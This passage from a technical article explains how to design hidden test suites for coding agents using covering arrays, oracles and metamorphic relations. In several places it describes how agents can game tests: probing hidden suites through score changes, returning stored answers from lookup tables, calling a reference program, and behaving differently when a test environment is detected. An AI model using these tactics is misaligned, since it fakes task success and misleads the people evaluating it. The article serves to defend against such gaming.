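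*Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, 2015) describes a Trojan in a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, with a 128-bit key. The Trojan monitors eight bits of the key. When all eight are 1, it switches the circuit from encryption to decryption or the reverse, and the output stays wrong until the key changes. Each of the 128 bits is a factor with two values, so there are $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible keys. An attacker could build a trigger from any pattern on any eight bits, which gives about 366 trillion options.

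The team compared each output with that of a clean AES implementation, so a wrong result was easy to recognize. The table shows how many tests in each suite set off Trojans with triggers of two, four and eight bits.

| Strength of the suite | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the suite | 11 | 37 | 112 | 252 | 720 | 2,462 | 17,544 |
| Tests that set off a two-bit trigger | 5 | 12 | 32 | 62 | 307 | 615 | 4,246 |
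| Tests that set off a four-bit trigger | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 73 | 153 | 1,294 |
| Tests that set off an eight-bit trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 178 |

At strength eight, 17,544 tests cover all 366 trillion possible triggers. An earlier method needed about 11 million tests for the same coverage.

The suites also set off the Trojan at strengths that didn't guarantee it. An eight-bit trigger has order eight, but one key in 256 sets it off, so a suite of several hundred varied keys will probably include one that does. The poster by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei shows the same effect in another program, where tests of strength five detected every planted fault, including some with orders as high as nine. If each factor had three values instead of two, only one input in 6,561 would set off an eight-way trigger, so a suite of the same size would be much less likely to include one by chance.

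In a follow-up, *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos varied the trigger's length, position and pattern. A suite whose strength was at least the trigger's length always set off the Trojan. When they kept the same eight trigger bits and tried eight different patterns, suites of strength two and three almost never succeeded, those of strength four and five occasionally did, and those of strength six and seven always did.

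Using an all-ones pattern made the first results look stronger than they might have otherwise. In the follow-up, the strength-eight suite activated an all-ones Trojan 272 times, but it activated Trojans with most other patterns on the same eight bits between 43 and 66 times. Detection requires only one activation, so the conclusion still holds.

Random keys did about as well as the covering array on the Trojans tested. In suites of equal size, random keys set off the two-bit Trojan four times and the array set it off three times. For one eight-bit Trojan, the counts were 71 and 67. But eleven random keys missed 1,649 of the 32,512 possible two-bit triggers, about 5%, while the array missed none.

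That advantage shrinks as the suites grow. Voyiatzis and colleagues couldn't count the missing patterns beyond six bits, but we can estimate them. A random key lacks a given eight-bit pattern with probability 255/256, so 17,544 random keys all lack it with probability around $10^{-30}$. Even across 366 trillion patterns, the expected number missing is practically zero. About 8,600 random keys would leave one pattern missing on average. An array of 17,544 keys guarantees coverage, but it saves no tests over random selection. Arrays save tests at low strengths, which most hidden suites for software will use.

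The AES experiments are a favourable case for the method. Every input bit was a factor with only two values, and the researchers knew the correct output for every key. A specification for a database or a compiler provides much less of this information, and the trigger could be a detail of a query that the tester didn't model.

Even in hardware, some triggers don't depend on a combination of inputs. A sequential Trojan activates only after a counter reaches a certain value, so a test that contains the right pattern once may not activate it. Simos suggests orthogonal arrays for these Trojans because they repeat every combination a fixed number of times, but such arrays don't exist for every number of inputs. Software that fails only after thousands of operations is similarly hard to trigger, and the tester has to include the length of the run in the model.

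Voyiatzis and colleagues also warn that a Trojan can stay inactive during testing by detecting signals that designers add to make a chip easier to test. Some malicious software likewise stays inactive when it detects an analysis platform. A program that responds to a sign of testing shared by every hidden test can pass the whole suite at any interaction strength. The remedy is to run the hidden tests under the same conditions as ordinary use, or to treat the test environment as another factor and vary it.

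## Generating the hidden suite and keeping it distinct from the visible tests

Once the tester has a model and a strength, a program can generate the array. Most generators try to cover every interaction in as few tests as possible, but a hidden suite mainly needs to cover the interactions that the visible tests miss.

### How small an array can be

An array of strength t needs at least $v^t$ rows, one for each combination of values of any t factors, and real arrays are usually somewhat larger. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) tabulates the smallest arrays known at the time. These are its figures for eight three-valued factors, the size of the SQL model without HAVING.

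| Strength | Lower bound $3^t$ | Smallest array known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 27 | 42 |
| 4 | 81 | 141 |
| 5 | 243 | 432 |
| 6 | 729 | 1,152 |

Thirteen rows is the minimum. An exhaustive computer search found only one 12-row array for seven such factors, not counting rearrangements, and none for eight. For triples, Colbourn and colleagues proved only that at least 36 rows are necessary, so someone may since have found an array with fewer than 42.

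Extra factors cost little. Four three-valued factors need 9 tests for pairs, and nine factors need 13. This slow growth follows from a short argument about random tests. A random row misses a given t-way interaction with probability $1-v^{-t}$, so N random rows leave this many interactions uncovered on average:

$$\binom{k}{t}v^t\left(1-v^{-t}\right)^N$$

If the average is below one, at least one array of N rows must leave nothing uncovered. Solving for N gives

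$$N > \frac{\ln\left[\binom{k}{t}v^t\right]}{-\ln\left(1-v^{-t}\right)}$$

The denominator is close to $v^{-t}$, which accounts for the growth with $v^t \log k$ described earlier. The formula gives 47 rows for pairs in the SQL model, so the bound is loose. Sarkar and Colbourn show that choosing rows more carefully tightens it. For 20 three-valued factors at strength five, the random argument gives 12,499 rows. The bound falls to the 8,117 mentioned earlier if rows are added one at a time and each must cover at least as many new interactions as a random row would on average.

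### Building an array column by column

AETG adds one row at a time, choosing each to cover many interactions not yet covered. Finding the best row is NP-hard, so AETG uses a good one. ACTS uses IPO, which works column by column.

For example, a query can use (1) or omit (0) each of four features: join, grouping, ordering and row limit. To cover every pair of feature values, the algorithm begins with the four combinations of the first two features: 00, 01, 10 and 11.

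It then adds the ordering column, choosing for each row the value that covers more new pairs. The first row gets 0, though 1 would also cover two new pairs. In the second row, 0 would repeat the pair "no join, no ordering", so the row gets 1. The third row gets 1 and the fourth gets 0 for similar reasons. The four rows now cover all pairs among three features.

The row limit is harder. The first row gets 0 and the second gets 1. In the third row, each value would cover two new pairs, and the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of 1. In the fourth row, 0 would cover two new pairs and 1 only one, so it picks 0. The two pairs still missing are ordering without a limit and a limit without ordering. One row can't hold both, so the algorithm adds two rows.

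| Test | Join | Grouping | Ordering | Row limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | any | any | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | any | any | 0 | 1 |

Five rows would have been enough, but a greedy algorithm takes the best immediate step and doesn't go back. Although putting 1 in the last cell of test 4 would have covered one new pair instead of two, the three pairs still missing would then have fitted into a single fifth row with join, grouping and ordering but no limit. The result would have been the five-row array that NIST prints in its introduction to the subject.

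The cells marked "any" can hold either value without affecting coverage. Grömping (2026) calls them "don't care" values in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*. In a hidden suite, the tester can use them to add combinations that the visible tests lack.

One extra row hardly matters here, but on very large problems greedy search can produce far more rows than necessary. Grömping's *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing* compares two strength-four arrays for 1,051 three-valued factors. The array from a mathematical construction has 1,051 rows, while the one from a commercial search program has 30,777.

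### Generators and constraints

Microsoft's PICT reads a plain text file. This one describes the SQL model with HAVING added.

```text
Join:      none, inner, left
Filter:    none, one, two
Grouping:  none, one, two
Ordering:  none, asc, desc
Naming:    plain, prefixed, renamed
Limit:     none, first3, skip1
Nulls:     none, salary, dept
Subquery:  none, table, column
Having:    absent, present

IF [Having] = "present" THEN [Grouping] <> "none";
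```

PICT covers pairs by default, and the option `/o:3` raises the strength to three. ACTS takes the same kind of information through a graphical interface or a file.

The last line of the file changes the column-by-column procedure in two ways. When the generator adds the HAVING column, it has 47 new pairs to cover instead of 48, because it removes the pair "HAVING without grouping". It also checks that the row can still become a legal query before it fills a cell, so every row without grouping gets "absent" in that column even if "present" would cover more pairs.

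Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that both tools can also start from existing tests and add only what is missing. This is probably the most convenient way to build a hidden suite. The tester writes the visible tests as rows of the model, gives them to the generator as a starting point, and keeps only the new rows.

According to Grömping, the ready-made arrays in NIST's library date from a 2008 search and are often considerably larger than the smallest known. Colbourn's tables, the standard list of the smallest known sizes, don't include the arrays themselves. The tables went offline in 2025 after Colbourn retired, but copies survive in the Internet Archive and on GitHub. For a small model, the free web tool CAgen generates an array directly.

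Any array is worth checking with a second program. Grömping found that one published recipe for a 24-row array of strength four leaves a ninth of the sets of four columns incompletely covered. For the SQL model, this check takes a few lines of code and almost no time to run.

### What seventeen single-feature tests leave out

Suppose the visible suite for the eight-factor model (without HAVING) has one query with every factor at its default, plus one query for each of the 16 non-default values that changes only that factor. Testers call this a base-choice suite. It resembles the visible tests in SpecBench.

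The default query contains 28 pairs of values, one for each pair of factors. Each of the other 16 queries adds seven new pairs, because its one changed value meets seven defaults. The total is 28 + 16 × 7 = 140 of the model's 252 pairs. For triples, the default query contains 56 and each of the others adds 21, which makes 392 of 1,512. Kuhn and colleagues give the general formula for the share a base-choice suite covers:

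$$\frac{1+t(v-1)}{v^t}$$

With v = 3 this is 5/9 for pairs and 7/27 for triples, which agrees with the counts.

The 112 missing pairs are exactly the pairs of two non-default values, such as an inner join with a descending order. The visible suite therefore never uses two features together.

Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults in which base-choice suites found as many faults as pairwise arrays did, with fewer tests. That result is weak support for using a base-choice suite as the hidden suite, because the agent has already dealt with the faults that these 17 tests can find.

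The tester can ignore the defaults when covering the missing pairs. That leaves two values per factor, so the tester needs a covering array for eight two-valued factors. Six rows are enough for up to ten such factors, by the theorem of Katona and of Kleitman and Spencer. In the table, 2 and 3 stand for the second and third values of each factor in the model.

| Test | Join | Filter | Grouping | Ordering | Naming | Limit | NULLs | Subquery |
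|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Serra and colleagues give an easy way to check this. With an even number of rows, a two-valued array covers all pairs if each value appears equally often in every column, no two columns are identical, and no column is a copy of another with the two values swapped. To see why, suppose that no row had a 2 under Join and a 3 under Filter. Then every row with a 2 under Join would also have a 2 under Filter. Both columns contain three 2s, so they would be identical, but they aren't.

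Covering every triple of non-default values takes 12 tests. For eight two-valued factors, Colbourn and colleagues list exact minimums of 6 tests for pairs and 12 for triples. Selensky's *Covering Array Problem* also gives 12 for triples.

These twelve tests contain no default values, so they miss triples such as "inner join, grouping by one column, no filter". Neither they nor the 17 visible tests contain any of the 672 triples with two non-default values and one default, so the two suites together cover 840 of the 1,512 triples. A fault that appears only in a join with grouping and no filter could go undetected by both suites, even though they appear to cover "all triples" of features.

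### When every test uses every feature

Using all eight features in each query keeps the suite small, but one failing combination of features may then make every test fail and hide other faults.

The isolated-features engine, which can't combine any join with any grouping, fails all six tests in the table. The tests would not detect a separate fault in combining a subquery in the column list with descending order.

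The alternative is to activate two features at a time and leave the other six at their defaults. That takes 112 tests, one for each missing pair. The join-grouping failure then affects four tests, one for each kind of join with each kind of grouping, and the subquery fault causes a separate failure. With three active features, a test contains three of the missing pairs, so the suite needs at least 38 tests. An ordinary 13-row array of strength two lies in between, since about a third of its cells hold defaults.

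| Active features in each test | Tests | Tests failed by the join-grouping fault | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| about 5 (ordinary array) | 13 | 4 to 8 | 38–69% |
| 3 | at least 38 | 4 or slightly more | about 89% |
| 2 | 112 | 4 | 96% |

The engine and its fault are the same in every row. If the engine passes all the visible tests, its held-out gap is 100 points under the first suite and 4 points under the last. Held-out gaps are therefore comparable only between programs tested on the same hidden suite. SpecBench's 35% for the database would probably have been quite different with fewer or more features per query.

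The two-feature suite contains no triple of non-default values, so an engine that handles every pair of features correctly but fails when three are combined would pass. It contains the 672 triples with exactly one default value, which the dense tests lack. Running the 112 two-feature tests and the twelve dense tests together with the visible suite covers all 1,512 triples. A covering array of strength three also covers them all, with 42 tests, but its failures are harder to interpret.

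The choice depends mainly on how much work it takes to get each expected result. A database query runs in milliseconds, so if a trusted program supplies the answers, there's little reason to cut a hundred tests. If a person has to work out each answer, six dense queries are a sensible first check, and the tester can add smaller ones when something fails. Researchers have designed locating arrays for the separate problem of finding which combination caused the failure.

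Dense queries can also look artificial. Critics of combinatorial coverage in machine learning have objected that most of the interactions it counts don't occur in natural inputs. Few people write a query with a join, two filters, grouping, ordering, renamed columns, a limit and a subquery. The engine should still handle such a query if the specification allows it, but failing on it is less serious for users than failing on a join with grouping.

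### Measuring the difference between two suites

Testers often inherit their visible and hidden tests and have to find out which interactions these tests already contain. They first describe each test as a row of the model, and can then count the interactions mechanically.

Kuhn and colleagues distinguish total coverage, the share of all t-way interactions that appear in the suite, from simple coverage, the share of sets of t factors for which every combination appears. In their example, four tests of four two-valued factors have 79% total coverage of pairs but only 33% simple coverage. The 17 visible SQL tests have 56% total coverage. Their simple coverage is 0% because they don't include all nine combinations for any pair of factors. Kuhn and colleagues' tool, CCM, reads tests from a spreadsheet file, respects constraints, lists the missing combinations and can add tests to cover them.

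Even a large, careful suite can leave gaps. Engineers used their judgement to build a set of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software, meant to cover normal operation and many fault scenarios, but it completely covered only 82% of the pairs of variables.

For gaming, the overlap between the two suites matters more than the coverage of either. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of this kind to compare sets of machine-learning data. In the form given by Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, with H for the t-way interactions in the hidden suite and V for those in the visible one, it is

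$$\frac{|H \setminus V|}{|H|}$$

The numerator counts interactions that are in H but not in V. A value of 0 means the agent has seen every interaction in the hidden suite, and a value of 1 means it has seen none of them.

Cody and colleagues tested the idea on a program that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained it on upright images and then gave it rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, including the digit and how dark the image was, and checked whether it contained a pair of values missing from the training data. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the program recognized 49% of the images with no new pair but only 18% of those with at least one.

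But the result depended on the choice of factors. One factor came from a neural network's compressed representation of the images, and without it, coverage did not correlate with error. Rotating an image barely changed the other factors. A set difference calculated from a poor model of a specification would be just as uninformative.

The ratio is also an incomplete guide to building hidden suites, because it measures how unfamiliar a suite is but not how complete it is. A suite with a single dense query scores 100%, so the tester should also count how many of the interactions missing from the visible suite the hidden suite covers.

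| Hidden suite | Tests | Set difference for pairs | Missing pairs supplied (of 112) | Missing triples supplied (of 1,120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense query | 1 | 100% | 28 | 56 |
| The six dense queries above | 6 | 100% | 112 | 308 |
| Twelve dense queries | 12 | 100% | 112 | 448 |
| Two features at a time | 112 | 44% | 112 | 672 |

The last suite supplies more of the missing triples than any other suite in the table. It has the lowest set difference only because its queries also contain many ordinary pairs of defaults.

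### Random tests as a rival

A tester could skip the arrays and draw random queries from the model. If every factor has v equally likely values, N random tests include a given t-way interaction with probability

$$1-\left(1-v^{-t}\right)^N$$

The next table compares this with arrays of the same size, which include every interaction by construction. In the last two rows, the random queries use only non-default values.

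| Target | Tests | Array | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given pair, full model | 13 | 100% | 78% |
| A given triple, full model | 42 | 100% | 80% |
| A given pair of non-default values | 6 | 100% | 82% |
| A given triple of non-default values | 12 | 100% | 80% |

A random suite the same size as the 13-query combinatorial suite covers about four fifths of the pairs on average, and it needs no algorithm. Including a given pair with 99% probability takes 40 random queries. The 27 extra queries add little work where expected results take no effort to produce.

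The array has almost no advantage over random queries for catching broad failures. The isolated-features engine fails on 44% of queries, so 13 random queries would all miss the problem only about once in 2,000 tries. The array helps with narrow faults, where only one pair or triple goes wrong.

Published comparisons are consistent with this. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing for detecting interaction triggered failures* (2015) found differences of only 10% to 30% when the array's strength equalled the number of conditions in the failure. The difference was much smaller when the failure needed fewer conditions, and the array was sometimes no better than random testing when it needed more. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei note in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator* that earlier comparisons had conflicting results. In their own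 deadlock experiment, random tests did nearly as well as the array at strength four.

Arcuri and Briand (2012) proved in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* that random testing approaches the effectiveness of combinatorial testing as the number of features grows. A covering array needs more tests as features are added, and a random suite of the same size becomes more likely to include any given pair of settings, because that probability depends only on the number of tests. Six tests cover every pair of settings for up to ten on-off features, and six random tests include a given pair with probability 82%. For 792 features the array needs 13 tests, and 13 random tests include a given pair with probability 98%.

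They also showed that constraints can make random testing arbitrarily worse. Suppose a feature is legal only when ten other on-off features are all on. There are 1,024 legal configurations without the feature and one with it. A tester who samples legal configurations at random would need about 710 of them for an even chance of trying the feature once, while a covering array has to include it. Each further prerequisite roughly doubles the number of samples needed. Specifications for real software are full of such dependencies, and I think this is the best argument for using covering arrays instead of random queries.

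The two methods also combine well. Sarkar and Colbourn found that early random rows cover about as many new interactions as carefully chosen ones, and that only the later rows benefit from a search. They therefore start with random rows, then search for rows that cover the last few interactions. For a system with 358 factors, Kuhn and colleagues similarly generated random tests in under a second, measured their coverage, and added tests until it generally exceeded 98%.

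### Using the hidden tests more than once

A hidden suite loses value each time someone reports a score from it, even if nobody reveals a test. The simplest cause is selection. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate programs, each with an even chance of passing any hidden test, and keeps the one with the best score on a suite of 12. If the results are independent, there's a 78% chance that the winner passes nine or more. It looks much better than the others, but we would expect it to pass only six tests on a fresh suite of 12.

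An agent that can submit repeatedly could also probe the hidden suite. It could deliberately break the combination of inner joins and grouping by one column. If the score then falls, at least one hidden test contains that combination. A developer who feeds hidden scores back into the search, or uses them as a training reward, in effect turns the hidden tests into visible ones with less informative output.

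Statisticians have the same problem with held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* that an analyst who chooses each analysis based on earlier held-out results can end up fitting the held-out sample without seeing it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the results on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added. This allows many more queries before the analyst overfits the held-out sample.

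The method suits samples of thousands of data points better than a short list of tests. In a suite of 12, one test changes the score by about eight percentage points, so noise large enough to hide the result of a single test would also hide a real difference between two programs. Reporting less and replacing the tests more often is more practical for small suites. The safest order is to freeze the program first, then generate the suite, run it once and publish only whether the program passed.

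### Making new suites from old ones

Generating a fresh suite doesn't require a new search, because swapping two columns of a covering array, or exchanging two values throughout a column, gives another covering array of the same strength. Serra and colleagues count $2^k k!$ arrangements for k two-valued factors, which is about 10 million for the six dense queries. SageMath's *Covering arrays* documents a function that relabels an array, and PICT can randomize its output with the option `/r`.

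A random arrangement is useful even for the first suite, because an agent can partly predict the default output of ACTS or PICT by reading the specification, listing much the same factors and running the same free generator. The agent can't predict an arrangement that depends on a secret random number.

Two columns can be swapped only if their factors have the same number of values, and constraints rule out some of those swaps. In the nine-factor model, swapping "none" with "by one column" in the grouping column could put HAVING into a query without grouping. Swapping "by one column" with "by two columns" is safe, because the constraint allows HAVING with both. The grouping column can't be swapped with any other column, since no other factor has the same constraint. The other seven three-valued factors can be rearranged freely, which still leaves $6^7 \times 7! \times 2$, or about 2.8 billion,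 arrangements. In the dense suite, values can be swapped only with other non-default values, because otherwise the queries would start to repeat interactions from the visible tests.

There are far fewer different queries than arrangements. Eight factors with two non-default values each allow only $2^8 = 256$ dense queries, enough for at most 42 suites of six without a repeat. Changing details that the model leaves open, such as the rows in the tables or the salary in a filter, creates more distinct tests without reducing coverage, and a program can't pass them by returning stored answers from earlier suites.

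Every new strength-two suite contains the same 112 pairs, only combined differently. If the six dense queries leak, another six would therefore mostly test what the agent may already have repaired. The tester should instead count the leaked tests as visible and calculate the difference again. The visible suite then covers all 252 pairs and 700 of the 1,512 triples, so the next hidden suite has to target the other 812 triples, 672 of which combine two features with the default of a third.

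## Fixing the expected results and checking that the suite is fair

A covering array supplies test inputs but not their expected results. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* describes finding those results as the method's most glaring problem. A test oracle is whatever determines the correct result of a test. Small error rates in the oracle add up. If each expected result in a suite of 42 tests has a 1% chance of being wrong, a correct program has a 34% chance of failing at least one test.

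Testing only for crashes avoids the problem but catches few faults. It would expose the fault in SpecBench's database, where grouped joins failed outright, but would miss a lookup table that returns the wrong rows.

### The fairness condition

A hidden test is fair if its expected result follows from the specification that the agent received. Some inputs have several correct results, so let A(x) be the set of all results that the specification allows for input x. A test on x should accept exactly the results in A(x), because rejecting any of them can fail a correct program and accepting others can pass a faulty one. The behaviour of real databases is irrelevant unless the specification refers to it.

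The SQL examples in this section use five employees and two departments, Sales (number 1) and Research (number 2).

| emp_name | city | salary | dept_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Oslo | 5000 | 1 |
| Bo | Oslo | 4000 | 1 |
| Cy | Bergen | 3500 | 2 |
| Di | Bergen | 3000 | 2 |
| Eli | Oslo | 4500 | NULL |

The test is Row A from the SQL model.

```sql
SELECT dept_name AS label, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
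JOIN departments ON dept_id = id
WHERE salary > 3000
GROUP BY dept_name
ORDER BY label DESC
LIMIT 3;
```

### Running a reference implementation

The quickest way to get the expected answer is to run the query on a trusted engine and store the output, here "Sales 2, Research 1". The developers of SQLite built the test collection sqllogictest this way, generating queries from templates and running them on MySQL or another trusted database, as DoltHub's *Getting to one 9 of SQL correctness in Dolt* (2019) explains. The collection has 6.7 million queries, too many to answer by hand. DoltHub's engine passed only 23.9% of them on its first run.

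The stored results also reflect the reference engine's bugs and arbitrary choices. For example, `SELECT 7 / 2` returns 3 in PostgreSQL and 3.5 in MySQL. If the specification doesn't define division of whole numbers, a test that accepts only one of these answers is unfair.

*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, avoids this problem by letting the agent run the original program as a reference. The agent can discover any behaviour that a test expects by running the same command, so the reference is in effect part of the specification. But the agent can also submit a program that calls the reference, much as Codex used GCC to fill its table of answers. The machine that runs the hidden tests therefore shouldn't have the reference installed.

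### Comparing independent implementations

Differential testing runs the same query on several implementations and compares the results. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis*, trace its use on databases to RAGS, a 1998 tool that found many bugs. The method works only for queries that all the engines are supposed to interpret the same way.

Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. This query falls outside the eight-factor model but shows the problem.

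```sql
SELECT 1 UNION SELECT 2 INTERSECT SELECT 2;
```

Under the SQL-92 standard, INTERSECT is evaluated first, so the result contains 1 and 2. SQLite's developers report that their engine and Oracle have both evaluated the operators from left to right, which leaves only 2. A tester who compared just those two engines would store an expected result that contradicts the standard.

If three implementations each have a 5% chance of getting a query wrong, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if their errors always coincide because all three programmers misread the same sentence, that figure rises to 5%, and a majority vote is no more reliable than a single implementation.

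Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, measured how often such agreement fails. They had coding agents write new tests for 106 problems from the programming-contest site AtCoder, then ran the tests on 20,375 programs that had passed the official ones. For each input, the expected output was the majority answer among eight accepted human solutions. The tests written by one agent, Codex, exposed 589 faulty programs, and those from five agents combined exposed 906.

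Xie and colleagues reduced 729 candidates to 589. They withdrew 125 because a larger vote among 80 accepted programs contradicted the eight reference solutions, and 123 of the 125 came from a single problem. In a separate experiment on newer contest problems, 15 correct answers lost the vote because several programs written by language models gave the same wrong answer. Brute-force programs, which try every possibility, settled the cases small enough to check this way.

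The audit also shows why inputs need checking. Across the five agents, Xie and colleagues confirmed 906 of the flagged programs but discarded 1,094 others because every input on which those programs failed broke the problem's stated rules. For a SQL suite, the model's constraints exclude some invalid inputs, but the tester also has to check the details that the model leaves open.

### Checking relations between outputs

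Metamorphic testing runs two or more related inputs and checks that their outputs have the expected relationship, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. For example, the cosine of x must equal the cosine of x + 360 degrees. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) notes that this is useful for databases because all the queries run on one engine, so differences between SQL dialects don't matter.

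*A Comprehensive Survey on Database Management System Fuzzing* (2023) describes one relation that splits a query into parts that must add up to the whole. A SQL condition can be true, false or unknown (when it involves a NULL), so three filtered queries, one for each outcome, must together return the same rows as the unfiltered query. The counts for Row A without its limit are as follows.

| Filter | Sales | Research |
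|---|---|---|
| `salary > 3000` | 2 | 1 |
| `NOT (salary > 3000)` | 0 | 1 |
| `(salary > 3000) IS NULL` | 0 | 0 |
| none | 2 | 2 |

An engine that ignored filters on grouped joins would return the full counts three times and fail the check. An engine that treated "more than" as "at least" would pass, because it would move Di from the second row of the table to the first and the columns would still add up. An engine that returned an empty table for every grouped join would also pass.

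A different relation catches the "at least" error. No employee earns more than 3,000 but at most 3,200, so raising the threshold from 3,000 to 3,200 shouldn't change the result. The faulty engine includes Di at the first threshold but not at the second.

*Equivalence Class Verification and Oracle-free Testing Using Two-layer Covering Arrays* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a combinatorial method. The first array combines classes of values, and the second replaces each class with specific members that should all give the same result. On the aircraft collision-avoidance module, 7,760 such tests detected 22 of the 41 planted faults without using any expected results. The method misses faults that affect every member of a class in the same way.

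The same check usually exposes a lookup table if one of the two queries comes from a visible test. If neither query is in the table, the code could return the same default for both and pass.

*Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) uses a relation that suits isolated features. It replaces part of a query with the constant that the same engine computes for it. The average salary here is 4,000, so these two queries should return the same people, Ana and Eli.

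```sql
SELECT emp_name FROM employees
WHERE salary > (SELECT AVG(salary) FROM employees);

SELECT emp_name FROM employees
WHERE salary > 4000;
```

A mismatch means the subquery works differently inside a filter than it does alone. If the engine calculates averages wrongly in both places, the results still match.

A relation must also follow from the specification. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a language model wrote 15 sets of property-based tests, which generate random inputs and check general rules about the outputs. Two sets rejected the trusted reference solution. Both required a Roman-numeral parser to reject "IIII", but the specification only forbade invalid characters.

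### Working out results from the specification

For Row A, a person can work through the clauses one at a time. The inner join drops Eli, who has no department. The filter drops Di, because 3,000 is not more than 3,000. That leaves Ana and Bo in Sales and Cy in Research, and descending order puts Sales first. The limit has no effect because the result has only two rows.

Each step should rest on a sentence in the specification, so this method checks fairness directly. It is slow, and people make mistakes, such as keeping Di. Two people working separately will catch many slips, but not a misreading they share.

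Language models can do the work faster if they have the full specification. Haeri and Ghelichi compared tests that a model wrote from a list of rules with tests it wrote from a short task description and an instruction to cover edge cases. On three tasks with tricky behaviour, the tests from the description failed correct code in 33% of checks, while the tests from the rules never did. In three separate runs without the rules, the model made the same unsupported assumption about how a function should handle zero, so repeated answers from one model aren't independent.

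Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests for 11 tasks with weak suites. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed on the known correct solution. One test required a function to decode HTML characters that it was meant to encode. Some of the failures came from faults in the test code, such as a wrong import, so 62% isn't the rate of wrong expected results. A language model judge had approved many of these tests, but running them on the correct solution exposed the problem.

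For the SQL suite, a tester can run every query on two engines from different developers and work out the disputed results by hand. The tester should also work out a sample of the agreed results by hand, because both engines may share an error. The tester can then use relations to extend the suite to many more thresholds and data sets with little extra work.

### Underspecified compositions

A specification can fully describe every feature and still not define the result of combining some of them. This query uses a left outer join, so Eli stays in the result with NULL as the department name.

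```sql
SELECT dept_name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
LEFT JOIN departments ON dept_id = id
GROUP BY dept_name
ORDER BY dept_name ASC
LIMIT 3 OFFSET 1;
```

The result depends on whether NULL sorts before or after the names. Modern SQL's *order by…nulls* compares the defaults of real databases.

| | NULL sorts lowest (MySQL, SQL Server) | NULL sorts highest (PostgreSQL, Oracle) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted groups | NULL, Research, Sales | Research, Sales, NULL |
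| Result after skipping one | Research 2, Sales 2 | Sales 2, NULL 1 |

The two results differ in their rows as well as their order. Modern SQL's *ID133* explains that the SQL standard leaves the default position of NULLs to each database, although that position must not depend on anything outside the ORDER BY clause.

In the eight-factor model, the ambiguity arises only when a query combines a left outer join, NULLs in `dept_id`, and either ascending or descending order. About 7% of the model's queries do, and every strength-three array must include both the ascending and descending versions. Covering arrays therefore find gaps in the specification as systematically as faults in the program, and an agent that resolved the ambiguity reasonably would fail the affected tests.

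The best remedy is to add a rule to the specification before the agent starts, such as that NULLs sort before other values in ascending order. A general rule like this doesn't reveal which combinations the hidden suite contains. If the specification already includes NULLS FIRST and NULLS LAST, the tester can put one of them in the query instead.

It's too late to add a requirement once the agent has finished, but the tester can accept either result. If the specification adopts the SQL standard, the tests can still require the engine to put NULLs in the same place in grouped and ungrouped queries. The tester can sort the rows before comparing them, an option that SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* calls "rowsort", but this works only when no limit has removed any rows. Datacadamia's guide to the collection advises against using ORDER BY and LIMIT in queries that might return NULLs.

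That advice makes results portable, but it also removes combinations that a hidden suite should test. A tester who must drop them can do so with a one-line constraint in PICT.

```text
IF [Join] = "left" AND [Nulls] = "dept" THEN [Ordering] = "none";
```

Ties cause a similar problem. If a query lists employees by department and keeps the first three, Cy and Di come first, followed by either Ana or Bo. Both answers are correct, so the test needs a short program that checks the order and the number of rows instead of comparing the output with one stored table.

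### Faulty tests in published benchmarks

Unfair tests can be common even in a widely used benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks, in which 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

The 138 audited tasks were ones that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage of flawed tasks is probably much lower across the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks found make up about 16% of all 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. Even 16% is high, given that three experts had screened each task in 2024.

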